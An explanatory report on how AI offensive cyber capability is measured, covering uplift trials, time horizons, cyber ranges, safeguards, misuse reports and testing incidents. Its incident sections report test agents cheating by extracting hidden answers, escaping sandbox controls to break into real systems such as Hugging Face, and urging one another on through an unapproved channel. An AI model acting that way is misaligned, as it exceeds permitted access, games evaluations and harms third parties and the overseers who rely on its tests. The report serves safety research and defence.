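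Unlike in RAND's follow-up, human help made a difference. The agent alone found many weaknesses in the outer zone but never got further, while most of the people who worked with it did. Participants intervened 1,131 times, most often to tell the agent what to do next. Human judgement may still help with choosing which leads to follow in a whole network, whereas a capture-the-flag task has one defined goal and an agent can keep trying until it finds the flag. But Yu and colleagues report a single autonomous run with one model, and a stronger model might not have needed the help.

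The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI. The group without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody in the AI group found, 11 of them in the two most serious grades. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a similar result from Hack The Box's benchmarks, where teams with AI were faster but the top human team solved more challenges.

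Actions outside the permitted area are a problem almost entirely for defenders. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent took at least one such action, compared with 2 of the 20 without it, and four people accounted for 87% of the AI group's total. A hired tester who touches a machine the client has not authorised can disrupt a business or break the law. Criminals have no permitted area to stay inside, so the same increase in ability is worth a little less to testers than to attackers.

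Yu and colleagues mention two studies of defenders other than penetration testers, though neither gives a comparable figure for uplift. Basque and colleagues studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They found that the benefit of AI depended on the user's expertise and that unreliable answers could cancel it out. Singh and colleagues found that analysts who monitor company networks used AI mainly to make sense of what they were seeing, and made the decisions themselves. There is much less measured evidence on how much AI helps people repair flaws or stop an intrusion in progress than on how much it helps them break in.

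### How quickly a trial goes out of date

RAND's trial used models from August 2025 or earlier, and its results came out in May 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the security tasks models can reliably complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. At that rate, task length would have more than tripled in the eight months between the trial's chatbots and the follow-up's agents.

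The biology trial's results are also dated. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 did better on the same questions, so wrong advice explains some of what looked like a limit on how much text can help a beginner.

Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, but they have to recruit new participants for a new trial. RAND's follow-up suggests that they can keep a trial useful without recruiting again by running each new agent on the same tasks. The results of people working without AI change slowly, so they can serve as the baseline for longer.

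Large effects are also easier to detect. By the same calculation as before, detecting a jump from 15% to 65% with 80% power would take only about a dozen people in each group, so trials of strong agents against no AI can be small and fast. Detecting marginal uplift, such as a rise from 26% with a free model to 28% with a new one, would take about 7,700 people in each group, while the largest study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had nearly 5,000 participants in total. Developers will therefore rarely be able to use a human trial to determine whether their next model adds anything to what attackers already have.

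## Tests of AI agents acting alone

In an automated test, evaluators set up a target, give an agent a goal and some tools, and use a program to check whether the agent succeeded. RAND's follow-up with Claude Code was a small test of this kind.

Evaluators mostly use three types of test. Capture-the-flag suites measure how many self-contained puzzles a model can solve at each level of difficulty. Time-horizon estimates convert such scores into the length of task a model can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would need. Cyber ranges measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack across a network.

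### Capture-the-flag suites

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) uses an AISI suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. That makes 355 attempts per model, so luck in any one attempt hardly affects the average. Scoring is simple because an attempt succeeds only if the model recovers the hidden text.

Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

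These suites are weak because each task tests a few skills in isolation. A solver can also assume that the target has a flaw, since the designers put one there. In a real network, an attacker has to decide where to look, drop leads that go nowhere and keep track of what has worked on earlier machines. A high score therefore shows that a model has many of the skills an attack requires, but not that it can combine them.

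### How a time horizon works

A score of 73% also means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks, and two suites of different difficulty will give the same model different scores. METR, a research non-profit, developed a measure for software engineering that gets around part of this problem by expressing difficulty in human working time. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied it to attack tasks. It has four steps:

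1. Experts do the tasks, and the evaluators record how long each one takes.
2. The model attempts the same tasks, and the evaluators record how often it succeeds at each.
3. The evaluators fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The chance generally falls as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

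The usual curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls with length. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and *b* is 1. The curve then gives it an 80% chance on 30-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is only a quarter of its 50% horizon. If *b* were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be seven and a half minutes. Two reports could therefore give very different horizons for one model without either being wrong.

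AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means AISI would expect the model to succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The figure does not measure how long the model takes. AISI warns that human time is an inexact guide to difficulty for AI, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

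### How fast the horizon is growing

Evaluators can estimate how long the horizon takes to double by comparing the best models released at different dates. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, did a similar study with ten professional security experts. It found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

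| Estimate | Doubling time | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The two Lyptus figures come from the same study, so the choice of starting date alone changes the implied growth from 2.3-fold to 4.3-fold a year. The estimates for recent years are closer together. AISI also calculates from METR's data that horizons in software engineering, a related skill, have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own estimate is based on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

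The studies agree much less on the horizons than on the doubling times. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Lyptus found about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026. Going from 6 minutes to three hours takes almost five doublings. At Lyptus's recent rate, that would take more than two years, but the models are less than one year apart. Most of the gap probably comes from differences between the studies. In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters lists single-shot evaluations among the limitations of the first study.

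If AISI's experts were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would come out twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time is distorted only if the percentage error in the human times changes with the length of the task. Suppose the horizon appears to rise from one hour to eight hours in 15 months, which is three doublings at five months each. If the "eight-hour" tasks really take four hours, there were only two doublings, at seven and a half months each.

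This is a realistic worry, because the long tasks have the least data. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks are eight hours or longer, and AISI has few timed results for them.

### Token budgets

The amount of work evaluators allow a model matters at least as much. They set this limit in *tokens*, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each a little shorter than an average English word. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task. It chose a low limit because, without a low limit, success rates are so high that it could not calculate a horizon.

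Giving every model the same limit makes the results comparable but understates what the models can do. A low limit may also understate progress by hiding some of the advantage of newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally perform better at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. The researchers compare testing with a low limit to examining a human expert under severe time pressure, and recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets.

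Lyptus's three-hour figure is for a budget of two million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the same findings, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it retried the tasks it had failed with a budget of 10 million tokens. Part of this increase may have come from the second try, since repeating only the failed tasks can raise a score but never lower it. Even so, the size of the change suggests that a horizon means very little unless it is reported with its token budget.

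These token budgets cost little. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens would cost about $6, far less than a criminal group would be willing to spend on a valuable target. The low-budget results are therefore better evidence about attackers with little money than about well-funded groups.

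A model can also get a high score without doing the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR reports that the resulting time horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts. Counting them as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures. Cheating is awkward to score in security evaluations because a model that breaks into the test's scoring system demonstrates hacking skill, but not the particular skill the task was meant to measure.

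By spring 2026, AISI's suite was too easy for the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks in every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Both models were well above the earlier trend, but AISI could not determine how far above because it had no tasks long enough for them to fail. The 4.7-month figure describes the period before these models, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

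### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine the separate skills. In The Last Ones, a simulated company network, the attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI assumes that the attacker already has some access to the network, so the range does not test how well a model gets in from outside. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the time-horizon tests.

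AISI counts completed steps as well as full successes, so it can compare models that never finish. In its April 2026 tests, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and completed all 32 in three of them. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

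The second range, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment in places like factories and power plants. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Published scores for Mythos Preview may differ because they come from different versions of the model.

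| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. A model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that succeeds six times could have one from about 26% to 88%, so the rise from three to six could easily be luck. Completing Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement because no earlier model had completed it.

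Neither range had anyone defending it, and AISI did not penalise models for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, a question Zero Energy was meant to answer.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agents' goal was to get administrator control of the research part of the network. They started with a computer connected to the network but no network account, and AISI gave them no hints.

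| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Constantin reports that the fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this range is probably above 74%, and luck is not a plausible explanation. How far the result applies to other networks depends on the test conditions.

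AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) gives this as a reason not to apply the results to public deployment. The test did not measure how much the safeguards would reduce the help an ordinary customer gets.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that automated protection was running on the machines, but no person or AI was responding to incidents. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice the attack and cut off the affected machines. The result is therefore better evidence about organisations whose networks nobody monitors overnight than about those with a competent team on duty.

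It's hard to say how much difference a defender would have made. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated network of 13 machines with and without an AI agent defending it. In one undefended session, the attacker won in just over four hours and took full control of 11 machines. In one defended run it still won, but it needed just over twelve hours and took only six machines. In another defended run, it took 11 machines in under five hours. Results also varied a lot without a defender, since a second undefended session ended in only partial success, and a handful of runs is too few to measure the defender's effect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, reports that the agents it tested triggered decoys and left warning signals under defensive pressure. Those agents were older than GPT-6 Astra, but being noticed would matter to a newer agent too.

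A configuration error in the network also gave the models better access at the start than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This weakens any claim that the models can get into a hardened network from outside, but it has less effect on the evidence about what they did once inside. The extra access was not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, presumably with the same error in place. Real networks contain configuration errors too, including some that survive expert review.

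However, the result is more impressive because the models had to find attack paths in Zero Energy that, as AISI points out, nobody had intentionally placed there. AISI had built a weak path into its earlier ranges for models to find. In Zero Energy, the models developed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in the earlier ranges.

Some smaller conditions made the range easier or less typical. One of Windows's built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. It also had no real users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that large companies accumulate, so in those respects it may have offered fewer openings than a real target. Zorz notes that AISI thinks a larger budget, better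 agent software or a person steering the agent could have improved the models' performance.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more cautious verdict on one of these models, concluding that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack "fully hardened" ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy had a configuration error and a protection turned off. Zero Energy is good evidence that careful design alone no longer guarantees safety from an unrestricted model, but it is weak evidence about a carefully designed network that people are also monitoring.

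### Saturation

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer shows which model is better, or by how much. It can still show that a new model has at least a certain level of ability.

Irregular's tests of individual skills show this. On simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94%, which left little room for improvement, and GPT-6 Astra scored the maximum of 100%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the score rose from 85% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, a larger difference than these scores suggest. The scores on avoiding detection, 51% and 52%, also fail to separate the models, but in this case because the newer model barely improved despite having plenty of room to do so.

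Small differences between high success rates can matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose one model succeeds at 99% of individual steps and another at 99.9%. On a suite of 71 tasks, both would usually score 70 or 71. If an attack had 32 independent steps and allowed no retries, the first model would complete it about 72% of the time and the second about 97%. This is one reason a range can still distinguish between models when a capture-the-flag suite no longer can.

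Evaluators can respond by writing newer or harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Evaluators can also make an old test harder by limiting how many tokens the model can use, as AISI does, but the score is then weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do without that limit.

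Tests can also measure time and cost. Zero Energy's success rate was already useless for comparing the two Astra models when AISI published it, because both had succeeded in every completed run. But GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor and cost about 60% less, a large difference to an attacker with many targets.

Harder ranges take longer to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". If the length of tasks that models can complete still doubled every 4.7 months, it would more than double while AISI built one such range. Evaluators therefore have to design each new range for models considerably stronger than any they can test it on.

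## What test results say about real attacks

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy range in every run. To conclude from this that attacks on real companies will soon increase, we must also assume that real targets resemble the test, attackers will adopt the model, safeguards won't stop them, and defenders won't improve just as fast. The last three assumptions depend on what attackers, developers and defenders will do, which the test doesn't measure.

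An invented example shows how the number of successful attacks can vary widely even when a model's test score stays the same. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and 100 succeed. A new model succeeds 60% of the time in a test, which would suggest 600 successes, but only 30% of the time against real targets. If attackers who adopt the model make a fifth of all attempts, and safeguards prevent half of those attempts from using it, 100 attempts use the model and 900 go ahead as before. Attackers then succeed 30 + 90 = 120 times. If defenders' improvements prevent 15% of these successes, 102 remain, almost the same as before the model existed. But if every attacker adopts the model and safeguards block nobody, there are 300 successes, or 255 after the defenders' improvements.

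### Whether real targets resemble the test

Tests overstate the danger when nobody defends the target, as AISI acknowledges of its early ranges, or when the task is much tidier than a real network. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which uses data up to November 2025, asks why there had not been many large, fully automated intrusions when models were doing so well on individual tasks. The best score on Cybench had risen from 10% in early 2024 to 82%, and the leading models' scores on Irregular's own hard tasks had risen from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60%.

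Irregular's explanation was that the models of 2025 were good at choosing the next command but poor at following a plan over thousands of actions, remembering what earlier actions had revealed, and abandoning a route that wasn't working. That explanation is now largely out of date, because Mythos Preview and the Astra models have completed long attacks on whole simulated networks. Irregular had warned against assuming these limits would last.

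Tests can also understate the danger. Evaluators usually test a model with one set of agent software and one way of prompting, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that attackers may build a better setup. Tight limits on how much a model can do have the same effect. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues allowed their model 30 commands per challenge, a limit that attackers wouldn't have to follow.

Both errors can affect the same test, as they probably did with Zero Energy, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

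### Where a model lowers the attacker's costs

Rodriguez and colleagues tried to make tests more relevant by starting from real attacks. They think the main risk is that AI makes the expensive stages of an attack cheap, and they borrow a method from economics to track this. Statisticians measure inflation by following the price of a fixed basket of goods. The Google DeepMind framework follows the cost of a basket of typical attacks in four steps:

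1. Choose representative attacks. The researchers picked seven kinds, including phishing, ransomware and other malicious software, denial of service (flooding a website so that nobody can use it) and attacks that use a zero-day.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each attack, using records of past intrusions and experts' estimates of what each stage costs.
3. Test models on the skills those bottlenecks require.
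4. Combine the results into an estimate of how much cheaper the model makes the whole attack.

Two models with the same average score on a general set of hacking puzzles can save an attacker very different amounts. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $8,000 for writing an exploit and $1,000 for researching the target. A model that halves the cost of research saves the attacker 5%, while one that halves the cost of the exploit saves 40%.

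Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now only of historical interest. It solved six of the ten easiest challenges and five of the other 40. Its success rate was 40% on skills such as avoiding detection and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made simple typing errors in commands or repeated small variations of an approach that had failed.

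That order reversed in Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra, where the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but only about half on avoiding detection. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, but the change in exploitation is too large to be explained by differences between the tests. The framework's advice to defenders is different now, because exploits have become a much weaker bottleneck for attackers, while getting through a network unnoticed still seems to be a real one. Ranges without defenders leave out the part of an attack that the strongest models are worst at, so there is good reason to think these ranges overstate the danger to a well-monitored company.

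Making an attack cheaper doesn't mean that anyone will carry it out. Rodriguez and colleagues use past misuse to decide what to test, but their cost score doesn't predict how many attackers will use a model.

### Adoption and impact

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who wrote their position paper at the technology company Cisco, focus mainly on adoption. They argue that evaluators measure capability but write as if they had measured risk, which also depends on how often attackers use the capability and how much harm results.

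They list four reasons attackers adopt a tool: it cuts costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little expertise, or helps them get past defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not attack before.

Their warning comes from an earlier field of research. A 2013 paper showed that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make an AI system misidentify it. More than 7,700 later works on the problem cite that paper, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using such changes to cause harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

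Evaluators may also be testing the wrong skill. Studies of AI and phishing mostly measure how convincing the emails are. But the researcher Cormac Herley has argued that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible people reply, in which case more convincing emails wouldn't help them.

To test their framework, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered at least 90% of them. Claude and GPT-4 were right a little over half the time, and Gemini a third of the time. The researchers judged the risk moderate because this help made attackers somewhat faster but did not let them attack on a much larger scale or let complete beginners carry out whole attacks.

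That judgement was reasonable for chatbots that gave advice. The same framework leads to a more worrying conclusion for the agents of 2026. Attempts are cheap, and one person can start many at once. RAND's follow-up with Claude Code suggested that this person needs almost no expertise. Getting past defences is the only part that has not clearly become easier. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said they would worry more about tools that automate the work after a break-in, or about an accurate open-weight model without safety training.

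The framework's weakness is that it doesn't weight its conditions for adoption. Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves say that AI-written phishing emails seemed to meet most of the conditions, yet few attackers appeared to adopt them. Because the framework fails on its main example, it can't reliably predict what attackers will adopt next. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that they have probably missed important factors, and that broad capability tests can serve as an early warning. They use the framework to choose which capabilities to study first, which is a much less demanding use than prediction.

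### Safeguards and defenders

Evaluators usually test for dangerous capabilities with some safeguards off, so evidence about safeguards must come from other sources. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals alone could not prevent the misuse they studied, because many of their questions also had innocent uses. Safeguards have since improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

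The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but it applies to jailbreaks that OpenAI already knew how to test for. An attacker who can try repeatedly has more than an 8.5% chance of getting an answer, unless account monitoring detects the attempts.

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so a new capability doesn't necessarily increase the number of successful attacks. A cyber range that stays the same from one model to the next cannot measure defenders' progress.

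### Documented misuse

Records of real misuse are the most direct evidence that attackers are adopting AI. In 2025, much of that misuse was fraud. Anthropic (2025) described a chatbot for romance scams, services that created false identities, and an AI-powered shop for stolen payment cards.

The best-known intrusion of that year was an espionage campaign called GTG-1002. By Irregular's account, the AI helped with reconnaissance, exploit development, planning movement through networks and handling data. People chose the targets, made the important decisions and checked the AI's work, because the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that did not exist. Irregular describes the attackers as a skilled team, so the case is evidence that AI made capable attackers more productive, but not that it made novices capable.

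In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first case in which the company believed an attacker had a zero-day exploit developed with AI's help. The criminals who had it planned to use it widely. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), their own mistakes probably hindered them, and the software's maker has since issued a fix. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. It is not clear whether the group could have written the exploit without AI, but a working exploit was evidently not enough for the campaign to succeed.

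Larger collections of cases give some idea of what attackers use AI for. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the most common use was writing malicious software, which 67.3% of the accounts did. Anthropic also found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It concluded that users' skill is a weaker sign of how dangerous they are than it used to be, and that how well they organise the AI's work matters more.

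These percentages don't describe attackers in general. Anthropic chose the 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail about them, and people who used Claude heavily probably left more detail.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, exploit development by a group of Chinese undergraduates, and break-ins linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. In CyberScoop's reading, AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the attacks as cheaper, not new. The two descriptions are compatible, because criminals can gain abilities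 that state hackers already had without inventing new kinds of attack.

The Next Web also reports that the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the stronger Fable or Mythos-class models was one of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another. This may mean the stricter safeguards on Fable and the limited access to Mythos worked. But Fable had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it caught.

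### What threat reports leave out

Each developer sees only its own users' activity, and no company sees what people ask an open-weight model on a private computer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected attackers to move to open-weight models as those models improved, which would make developers' reports less complete as the problem grew.

Victims don't supply the missing information about real attacks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by AI agents in July, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Other victims don't notice the intrusion, as Anthropic discovered when its own models accidentally broke into real companies that spring and summer.

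The number of banned accounts is also a poor guide to trends, because it can rise when misuse increases or when the developer gets better at finding it. Threat reports have no control group, so they can't measure uplift the way a RAND trial can. They clearly show that criminals and state-aligned groups have adopted AI, but not how many additional attacks succeeded as a result.

### The Hugging Face incident

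The clearest evidence that test performance carries over to real systems came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation, ExploitGym, which tests how well models can exploit vulnerabilities. To find the limits of what the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out its usual classifiers (OpenAI, 2026). The agents were supposed to have no access to the open internet, but they got around the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

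OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI never intended to release. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an independent investigation by METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel OpenAI had not approved.

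Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the break-in did not improve their scores. OpenAI thinks they attacked partly because they rarely gave up on a task, even one that looked impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating but wrongly believed the grading program would require more.

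Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the activity was unethical and declined to take part. Others had doubts but continued after another agent told them to go ahead.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and stopped it. It found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack records, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own computers. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its evaluation to the incident, and it said so publicly the next day.

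The Hugging Face incident weakens the argument that success in a simulation proves little. Agents reached several internal systems at a real company with working detection. But this was only one company, and it faced hundreds of agents with a great deal of computing power and few safeguards. The incident also casts doubt on high test scores, because an agent that finds the answers online may get credit for skills it did not use.

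### The pause and the new rules for testing

OpenAI had missed some warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the people who responded to a related problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI already had automated monitoring of models' written reasoning but was not using it on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That version has some advantage, since OpenAI improved it using what it learned from the incident.

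In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August. OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the incident and to early evidence that Astra, which was not involved in the incident, might be its first model with Critical cyber capability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically.

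The new rules apply to testing as well as training. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for computers that run code written by models, and it has designed its networks so that a single breach should not give access to the internet. It monitors all evaluations in which models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level use tools. If the monitor raises a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) adds that the company will recommend security controls to outside testers.

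OpenAI also simulated the situation to see whether models would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that, without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the simulation around one known incident, and the next incident may be different.

Other testers then found incidents of their own. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests run with Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Two of the organisations had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. AISI's *Incident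 Report* describes agents that targeted real people and tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | 6 of 141,006 runs reviewed | 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access during the test | Blocked, but agents got around the controls | Available by mistake | Available on purpose |
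| Who first noticed | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |
| Effect outside the test | Access to some private data and credentials | Access to three organisations' systems | No real-world harm found |

The rates for Anthropic and AISI, about 0.004% and 8%, come from very different tests. AISI's runs all used difficult ranges with open internet access, and in some of them a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Results also varied by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of AISI's 122 runs but took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions recorded.

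The programmer Simon Willison thought AISI's result entirely unsurprising, given that the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. AISI had allowed this so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it admits it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, and evaluators will have to justify any internet access. These controls can make tests less accurate, because an agent that can't reach the internet may do worse in a test than it would for an attacker who doesn't restrict its access.

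## Capability thresholds and the rating of GPT-6 Astra

Test results don't settle whether a developer should release a model, so most large developers commit in advance to a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. METR introduced the idea behind the policies that set out these commitments in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a policy. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every Forum member has a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

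### From a score to a decision

A developer first works out how a model could contribute to serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends writing scenarios that specify the attacker, the flaws, the techniques and the likely damage. The developer then defines the ability a model would need in those scenarios, chooses tests for it, and commits to extra safeguards for any model that has it.

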